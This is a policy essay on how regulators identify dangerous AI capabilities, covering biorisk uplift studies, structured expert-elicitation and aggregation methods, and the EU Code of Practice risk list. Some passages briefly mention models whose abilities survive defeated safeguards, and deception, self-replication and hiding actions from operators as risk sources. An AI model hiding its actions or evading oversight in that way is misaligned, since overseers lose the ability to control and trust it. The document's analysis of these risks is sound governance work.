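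The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) warns that combining AI agents with biological tools can create abilities that testers would not see in either alone. The Forum, which represents leading AI developers, drew on experts from its member firms and from outside. A year earlier, Pannu and colleagues had noted that no published study had measured the risk of combining tools. The Forum's brief cites some evidence published since then, a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

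The Forum also says that some developers are well placed to evaluate these combinations themselves, a conclusion that suits its interests as an industry body. Its main warning is more persuasive because it implies extra testing of its members' products. The warning also makes it harder to set review triggers for models. If a regulator examines an agent only at release, nothing triggers another review when a university publishes a new tool that the agent can use.

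### No agreed danger point

Experts who agree that a capability belongs on the list may still disagree about how much of it is dangerous. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that this is harder to settle in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw can write the exploit and run it, so testers can observe a complete attack on a computer. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually, with no clear threshold.

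Without an agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities, officials may have to improvise one. According to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on its cyber abilities. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and public access later returned. SecureBio fears a similarly rushed decision about biology, which officials understand less well. It recommends standard tests and independent evaluators with proper access to the models. SecureBio makes such tests and would benefit from that policy, but the Fable episode supports its case.

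SecureBio combines several biology tests into one index, which has risen over successive generations of models. The index does not show at what score a model becomes dangerous. Some newer models also score lower than their predecessors because their developers trained them to refuse risky requests. A highly capable model could therefore fall below a threshold on the index simply because it refused to answer, and its ability would remain if someone defeated the safeguards. Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by counting a model's ability whether or not safeguards suppressed it.

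Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because one may switch off a model's refusals while another tests the same model as sold. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have set up a working group to address this, with technical input from SecureBio. Its members come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that test AI systems' biological abilities. They plan to agree on shared terms and on the minimum a test report should contain. They will also separate what a result shows about a model's ability from what it suggests about risk. The conventions will be voluntary. The group does not aim to set a common danger threshold, but applying one would require comparable results.

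### The sceptics and the laboratory trial

Some researchers doubt that the evidence justifies so much attention to biology. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published studies and judged many of them speculative or weak in method. In one early study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but no comparison group did the same with only the internet. RAND then tested 45 people and OpenAI 100, both with such a comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving full details. The contractor Gryphon Scientific worked on three of these four studies, so they are not fully independent.

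The deeper objection is that the studies measured access to information, which is an early step in a long chain. An attacker also has to make the pathogen, test it and release it. Peppin and colleagues found no study linking better information to success at the later steps. They were also doubtful about design tools, because computer predictions often hold up poorly in the laboratory. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain and concentrate on models built for biology. Several members of the group worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell general-purpose models and would gain from that shift, though others came from universities and a public-interest institute.

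Pannu and colleagues had already partly answered this in their 2024 preprint. They argued that studies of a few dozen people using 2023 models could not settle what later models would do, and that a test of attack planning provides almost no information about models that do not use ordinary language. Both points are fair and explain why the early studies failed to rule out a danger, but neither is evidence that one exists.

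The best evidence so far on what novices can do in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots of the time, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

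Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

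So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to well over a doubling. The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that chatbots made no difference.

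In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% for novices with chatbots and 12% for those without, overestimating both the novices' ability and the chatbots' help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that learning the result and each other's forecasts brought their estimates of biological risk noticeably closer together. Workshop participants had been making much the same judgement without evidence from an experiment of this size.

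One of the trial's senior authors described its limits in a post for the AI testing organisation METR (2026). The trial covered only novices doing established laboratory work, and nobody has run a comparable trial with teams of experts attempting something new. It may also understate what people could achieve once they learn to use the models well. In the chatbot group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post suggests holding a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This one cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the better-known biology benchmarks.

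*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, and found that those with models did far better. This result and the trial's are compatible if manual skill is the main obstacle. A list entry such as "helps people make pathogens" is therefore too coarse, and should specify whom the model helps and with which step. Experts already have the manual skill, so the trial offers little reassurance about them or about the design tools on Pannu and colleagues' list.

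### What the experts keep to themselves

More precise entries would also give attackers more information. An entry such as "can help a pathogen evade immunity" tells an attacker nothing new, but it is also too vague to be much use to a tester. A usable test would specify the property to change, the tool to use and the result that counts as success. An attacker could follow those details as a plan, so the most useful part of a list often should not be published.

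Pannu and colleagues report that some companies withhold the content of their biosecurity tests for this reason. They cite Anthropic's threshold at the time, which was a 25% gain in accuracy on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. Anthropic had not disclosed the questions, so outsiders could not judge whether a 25% gain was alarming or trivial. De Mooy's proposal for cyber tests, to publish the threshold and keep the method secret, works less well here because a score on hidden questions means little to people who have not seen them, whereas the length of an encryption key means the same to everyone.

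Secrecy can also hide mistakes from outsiders, a weakness the White House's cyber framework shares. Experts usually propose sharing details within a trusted group. Pannu and colleagues want secure infrastructure for developers to exchange tests with one another and with their governments. The Federation of American Scientists reports support for publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to selected people. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks of publishing their trial, and the board authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the kind of chatbot being tested. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but it would be better if no one with a stake in the result helped decide whether to publish it.

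A trusted circle can catch technical errors if its members don't all share the same assumptions, but the overlap between the workshops is a reason to think they do. The circle also leaves out many of the people who most need the tests. A university group that has just trained a protein model may have neither the biosecurity staff nor the government contacts that large AI companies have. If the detailed tests circulate only among companies and governments, that group will have to work from the published categories, and may release the model's weights before anyone has checked them.

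## Turning expert opinion into estimates

A regulator with a list of capabilities still needs to know how dangerous each one is before it can choose a threshold. An open discussion among experts is a poor way to find out. Suppose five specialists discuss the risk that, in the coming year, criminals will use a certain model to shut down hospitals across a country. The first to speak says "perhaps 2%". The others adjust from that figure, even if they arrived with a very different one in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. The most junior member would have said 30%, but keeps quiet after a former intelligence chief agrees with the first speaker. The minutes record that the group thought the event "unlikely but serious", although one member takes "unlikely" to mean one chance in a hundred and another takes it to mean one in five.

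In structured expert elicitation, participants write down numerical estimates before they hear anyone else's. Methods differ in how much discussion they allow afterwards and how they combine the answers.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, the participants don't meet at all. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to work that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963. It usually has four steps:

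1. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and may keep or change the first estimate.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving.

Anonymity removes the influence of seniority, but experts still feel pressure to agree with the majority. An expert whose estimate is far above everyone else's may have misread the question, or may know something the others don't. She should move towards the others' estimates only if she misread the question, so the reasons behind an estimate matter as much as the estimate itself.

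For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess AI risks in general. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but each specialist estimated the severity only of those they claimed to know about, so 34 to 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the specialists saw charts of the group's answers and read each other's anonymous comments.

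The panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The panel thought practical, affordable measures would lower the two highest figures to about 12% but leave every risk at 5% or more.

The ranking is less useful than it looks for drawing up a list of dangerous capabilities. "Dangerous capabilities" is a single entry that covers deception, persuasion, weapons design, hacking and self-proliferation, so a regulator can't use the ranking to decide which of these to test for first. The entry also overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a model's help in making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

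The form of the question affected the ranking too. When the organisers asked participants to pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. After a pilot, the organisers also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. They warn that small changes of this kind could move a risk across the 10% line.

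After three rounds, participants gave similar estimates of the typical harm but still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, the worst level. The average of 21.5% is therefore not a consensus estimate. Saeri and colleagues rightly say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, but that argument applies to their results only if the figures are roughly correct as probabilities.

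### Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) keeps the private estimates but adds a discussion between them. Each expert first studies the evidence and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this four-number format to reduce overconfidence, since naming the extremes makes people think about how they could be wrong. The experts then discuss their answers with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula.

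Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts revised this figure for an imaginary model, knowing only the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest of the five chosen tasks and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to work alone, five to talk and two and a half to revise their estimates.

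Participants estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven people answered every question. The organisers discarded the answers of two participants who had misread the question. The five-minute discussion was supposed to catch such mistakes but was evidently too short.

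Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) allowed more time in a later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine were asked to estimate ten factors in a single ransomware scenario, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network, at five levels of AI ability. A full set came to 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons, followed by a second round. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable, which is a problem for regulators because they most need estimates for models that don't exist yet.

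Because experts' time is scarce, the same team also had a language model play five specialists with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones, but it often predicted smaller increases in quantities and gave narrower ranges. Five personas based on one model probably share its mistakes, so the narrower ranges don't show that its estimates were more reliable.

### Ways to combine the answers

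After the last round, the organisers still have several numbers and may need one. Suppose the five specialists in the hospital example privately put the yearly risk at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. There are three common ways to combine their estimates p₁ to pₙ:

- The median is the middle value when the estimates stand in order, here 2%.
- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n. The five estimates add up to 38.5%, so the mean is 7.7%.
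- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability, p = o / (1 + o). The five odds give a combined value of about 0.0298, which is a probability of about 2.9%.

If a rule requires a review of the model at 5%, only the arithmetic mean triggers one, almost entirely because of the fifth expert's estimate.

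| Method | All five experts | Without the fifth | If the fifth had said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.7% | 2.1% | 13.7% |

None of the three methods is correct in every case. The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30% adds six percentage points to the combined estimate. But it also lets one careless or alarmist participant trigger a review. The median prevents that by ignoring how extreme the highest estimate is, even when the person who gave it is the only one who has seen the hospitals' networks. The geometric mean of odds is a compromise that responds to the ratios between estimates, but a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

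Officials should choose the method for combining experts' estimates before they see them, because otherwise they can pick the method that gives the result they prefer. Published figures are also hard to compare because studies use different methods. Saeri and colleagues report means, and the ransomware study draws equally on each expert's range, which works like an arithmetic mean. The biosecurity studies described below mostly report medians.

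### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

All three methods give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know. In the hospital example, the organisers might ask how long particular hospitals took to recover from past attacks.

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so eight of the 20 true answers might fall outside them.

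The organisers then calculate two scores. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by luck. The information score, I, is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise look well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is w = C × I, or zero if C falls below a chosen limit. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the organisers calculate the combined estimate:

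p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

In the hospital example, giving the fifth expert zero weight and the other four equal weight would lower the combined estimate to about 2.1%. If she did well enough on the seed questions to receive half the total weight, the estimate would be about 16%. The seed questions can therefore determine whether a review takes place, and good ones are difficult to write about events that have never happened.

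The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar, though simpler, with its survey about the laboratory trial of mid-2025 chatbots. It scored 77 people's forecasts on 12 questions against the trial's results, and looked separately at the 15 people who did best. Ten of these were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, and five were biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15. The virologists' median forecast was that 40% of novices with chatbots would complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters' was 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but knowing the laboratory work did not guarantee a good forecast of how well beginners would do it.

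Choosing the best forecasters made little difference to the estimated risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median probability was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 participants. That difference is small relative to the spread of answers in the full group, where the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. It is also uncertain whether someone who correctly predicts a laboratory trial can predict an epidemic.

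### GovAI's estimates for bioterrorism

A regulator could also ask experts about the separate steps of an attack and calculate the risk from their answers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. He considered one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. For each of three groups of people (biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else), he multiplied five numbers and then added up the results:

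yearly risk = A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people in the group, and L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those people who could also manage the practical side of an attack without being stopped. R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. Multiplying the risk by D, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year.

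Righetti estimated the risk twice, first without the new AI abilities and then with AI systems that had passed two tests. The first test requires a controlled trial to find that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. The second requires AI to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. A trial of mid-2025 chatbots found no such gain on related laboratory tasks, so the second risk estimate is about future systems.

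Eleven reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, then made their own estimates. The table gives the yearly risk of an epidemic.

| Estimate | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Righetti, after both tests | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Reviewers, after both tests | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |

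Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, while the reviewers estimate a rise from 2,000 to 8,000. All these figures assume no new safeguards.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. They also filled in an interactive version of his model, though their final answers could differ from its results. Righetti acknowledges that this gave them more information but also anchored them. He deliberately invited experts with different published views, which helps, but reviewers who start from the same draft are still likely to give answers close to it.

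The reviewers' range also hides some of their disagreement. The 5th percentile in the table is the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles, and the 95th is the median of their 95th percentiles. If three experts gave ranges of 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.2% to 1%, and 5% to 20%, the combined range would be 0.2% to 1%, which matches the second expert's range and overlaps neither of the others. As in this example, some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

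The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Righetti assumed that more people would try to create a virus if AI made it easier, so he doubled the share of science graduates and of other people who would try. With his rounded figures, leaving those shares unchanged would lower the final risk by about two-fifths. No test of an AI model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so a regulator who converts test scores into risk has to get that number from another source.

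Righetti also converts deaths into money, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. At that rate, the 12,000 additional deaths a year would cost roughly $100 billion, and a million deaths would cost $8.75 trillion. Saeri and colleagues treated a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally catastrophic, so people who gave the same answer in their study may have been imagining very different disasters.

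### When the models overtook the forecast

A larger study asked for forecasts without first showing participants an author's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

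The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

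If a regulator had asked this panel when models would reach the level of top virologists and scheduled its next list revision for that date, the revision would have come about five years late. A trigger tied to the test result would have prompted the revision on time.

It is less clear how the estimate of risk should have changed once the scenario came true. When the institute surveyed its 77 forecasters for the laboratory trial, months after o3's result, their median for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%, not near the 1.5% that the earlier forecast would have suggested. The comparison is loose because they were a different group and more of them were superforecasters. Some may not have known about the result. Others may have decided, once a model had passed the test, that the test mattered less than people had thought. Either way, a regulator can't assume that an estimate made for a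 hypothetical situation will still hold when the situation arises.

The panel in the first survey underestimated how quickly models would improve at answering virology questions, while people in the second overestimated how much a chatbot would help a beginner with lab work. Adjusting all expert forecasts in one direction would therefore make some of them worse. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, so a surprising result at one step did not much change most people's view of the whole chain.

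The experts' comparisons between policies may be more reliable than their estimates of the level of risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. A generally pessimistic expert would probably give high figures both with and without these measures, but could still be right that they remove most of the added risk.

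### False precision and hidden guesses

Critics object that a number gives a false impression of precision when nobody has observed the event. An insurer can check a forecast of house fires against last year's fires, but there is no such record for epidemics caused by a single attacker with the help of AI. The ranges show how little the experts know. Righetti's estimate of the annual risk with the new AI abilities runs from about one in 700 to about one in eight. He also found that uncertainty grew with each added assumption about the real world. The reviewers' range covered roughly a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for the expected deaths. People quote the 1.0% and forget the range. Murray and colleagues, who ran the ransomware study, advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

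Defenders reply that applying a verbal threshold requires the same guess but leaves it unstated. Executive Order 14110 did not specify what made a risk "serious". An official applying that word to a model would have had to guess how likely and how bad the harm would be, and nobody else could have seen or questioned that guess. Writing down the numbers lets others examine it. In the hospital example, the experts who said 0.5% and 30% might find that they agree about how many criminals would attack and how often they would get in, and differ only over how quickly hospitals could restore their systems. They could then look for evidence about that. Murray and colleagues give the same reason for publishing detailed figures that they don't yet trust.

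The reply is a convincing reason to ask for numbers, but not to let a combined estimate trigger a review automatically. The same five answers can yield 2.0% or 7.7% depending on the formula, so whether they exceed a fixed limit of 5% is arbitrary. The regulator would do better to ask the fifth expert what she knows. A test score is a more practical trigger because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and the experts' estimates can help decide which score should prompt a review. The regulator should then publish each expert's answers without names, as Saeri and colleagues did with their data, so that others can check whether a different formula would have moved the threshold.

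## Drafting by negotiation: the EU Code of Practice and the standards committees

When the EU AI Office drew up the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, participants could influence one another, unlike experts who write down their estimates in private. Hundreds of participants commented on the same drafts, and the model developers also met the drafters separately. Everyone knew that the Code would achieve little unless the developers agreed to sign it. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, but its articles do not list them, so the drafters had to.

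### Participants and chairs

Anyone could answer a public consultation, which the drafters used as the basis for their first draft, but people who wanted to join the drafting had to apply. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Organisations needed an entry in the EU's Transparency Register, which lists lobbyists, and developers had to show that they did business in the EU or planned to. The call came out on 30 July 2024 and closed on 25 August, so a small organisation could easily have missed it over the summer holidays.

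The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants joined one or more of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the identification and assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and risk management inside companies. Under the call, the identification group, which was responsible for the list of risks, was to work from a proposal by the AI Office. The regulator's staff therefore supplied the starting point, as CAISI's staff had done with their questions.

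Thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired the groups. The AI Office chose them from the applicants for their expertise and independence, and ruled out anyone with a financial interest. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance. One of Schaake's vice-chairs, Anka Reuel, co-wrote the sceptical review of biological risk by Peppin and colleagues.

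The chairs had to combine the submissions into a Code that reflected them "as far as possible" while still implementing the Act convincingly. Participants did not vote on the text, so the chairs had a great deal of discretion. They could follow one well-argued comment over thirty identical letters. Participants who opposed a change could not formally block it, and could only hope that the chairs would explain it.

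### Written comments and closed workshops

The chairs published three drafts and took written comments on each.

| Draft | Published | Comments closed | Days to comment | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |

Each working group also met online to discuss the drafts. In every round, the AI Office invited model developers to additional workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission announced that the workshops would follow the Chatham House Rule and that all participants would receive high-level minutes. Confidentiality may have made the developers franker, but people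 cannot properly answer arguments they have seen only in summary. Other participants later complained about the developers' access.

The chairs met separately with developers and, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also with representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Public bodies from outside the EU attended as observers. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes extra workshops that the chairs planned for the last round, for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models.

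The first draft drew 354 submissions. To publish the second draft on time, the chairs had to read about 17 of them a day while rewriting the text. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that suggestions they had adopted might not remain in the final Code, and that they might have left a passage unchanged because they had not reached it. Comparing the two drafts therefore reveals little about whose arguments persuaded them. The chairs had far more time after the third draft, but they published no fourth, so the public first saw the last changes in the finished Code.

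### Six risks in the November draft

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six systemic risks:

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- the automated use of models for AI research, which could speed up development unpredictably;
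- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

They separated these risks from their sources, which they divided into three kinds. Capabilities are what a model can do, and the draft called some of them "dangerous", including offensive cyber skills, self-replication, deception and long-term planning. Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as deceive people or show bias. The third kind is the model's circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how many people use it. In the hospital example, the ability to find flaws is a capability, a tendency to hide its actions from its operator is a propensity, and a connection to the hospital's network is a circumstance. Together these make a large-scale attack possible, and that attack is the systemic risk.

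Two of the six risks did not fit this scheme well. Automated AI research is something a model does, and the draft did not specify any resulting harm beyond "unpredictable developments". Discrimination is a harm, but a model can cause it without advanced abilities.

The chairs presented the list as unfinished and asked participants what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent. The draft also let developers identify further risks, such as major accidents and large-scale surveillance. CAISI's request on agents did much less to invite suggestions for missing risks.

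### What the chairs changed in December

The chairs merged automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight", and also added automated AI research to the list of capabilities. They narrowed the entry on manipulation to large-scale harm that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities. The earlier version had also covered loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, which are much harder to trace to one model.

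Below the main list they added a second, "additional risks for consideration". It included privacy infringements, the two kinds of abusive image that the chairs had asked about, interference with critical infrastructure, and harm to the environment and to animals. Signatories would have to consider these when looking for further systemic risks. In November this had been optional, so the additional risks gained some weight on paper. Critics saw a hierarchy in which serious harms to fundamental rights came second.

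The chairs said they wanted a clear list of selected risks as a starting point, with room for others as they became "more defined and actionable". They removed the word "dangerous" from the heading on capabilities and added that capabilities are not risks in themselves, a distinction that Raman and colleagues also draw.

Their explanation did not mention the merger of automated AI research with loss of oversight. The merger makes sense because an ability to do research is not a harm, but it could also hide a risk. If a company's models do most of its research under close human supervision, its testers could conclude that people are still in charge and never ask whether development has become too fast for anyone outside the company to keep up.

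The chairs did link a change in a different provision to comments. In November they had wanted the safety report a developer sends to the AI Office to match the one it used for its own release decisions. Some respondents objected that this was burdensome and could backfire. As an example, the chairs said company lawyers might start vetting research into systemic risks before it began. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked for the developer's reasoning instead. They did not name the respondents, so outsiders could judge the argument but couldn't tell whose interests were behind it.

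### The March draft and fundamental rights

By March 2025, the chairs had cut the main list to four risks. They had moved discrimination to a separate part of the appendix, with the other risks to fundamental rights, for developers' "potential consideration". Sixteen organisations and individuals, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, protested in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They argued that developers would no longer have to investigate these risks and could choose which to examine. Outside assessors would then check only the risks that the developer had chosen.

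For the abusive images, the change was smaller than the letter suggests. They had never been on the main list, and the chairs had moved them from the risks developers had to consider to those they could consider. Discrimination moved much further, from a main risk to an optional one.

In their letter, the signatories describe and answer three arguments for the March draft. The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. These frameworks are policies describing how AI developers manage severe risks. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited included a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. Their reply is convincing because a list based on what companies already do will leave out whatever companies have neglected.

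The second argument was that harm to fundamental rights arises mostly in finished products, so the companies that make those products should deal with it. An employer's hiring tool may discriminate because of how the employer set it up, which the model's developer cannot see. But if the model itself marks down applicants with foreign names, hundreds of hiring tools may inherit the same fault, and only the developer can correct it at the source. The chairs had warned in December that models could pass on discriminatory patterns to many products.

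The third argument was legal. The AI Act defines systemic risks as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In December the chairs had attributed discrimination to a model's propensities, not its capabilities. On this reading, discrimination is not a systemic risk under the Act, even if it harms many people. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this reading excludes any harm to fundamental rights that does not come from a model's technical lead over others. CDT's European office also signed the joint letter, which argues that wide reach or foreseeable harm is enough to make a risk systemic. The letter cites politicians who negotiated the Act and took the same view.

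The narrower reading fits the words "specific to" better, but participants had some reason to expect the broader one. The AI Office had summarised the definition in its original call as three alternatives joined by "or", only one of which concerned high-impact capabilities. Nearly 1,000 participants had been discussing the list's contents for months without agreeing on its purpose.

Other participants also objected to the draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three of the working groups, complained that it moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the four remaining risks. The company, which hosts freely downloadable models, had disliked the selection since November and wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns, without having to predict the technology years ahead. Its objection shows that the chairs weren't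 simply choosing between industry and civil society, although Hugging Face would also benefit from lighter duties for developers of open models.

The letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. Developers have bargaining power over a voluntary text, but the Commission had some too, because it could issue binding common rules if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. Cutting the list did not persuade Meta, which refused to sign on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final Code. UGGC Avocats (2025) quote Meta's objection that the Code contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

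### The final list

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. For signatories, four "specified" risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

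| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
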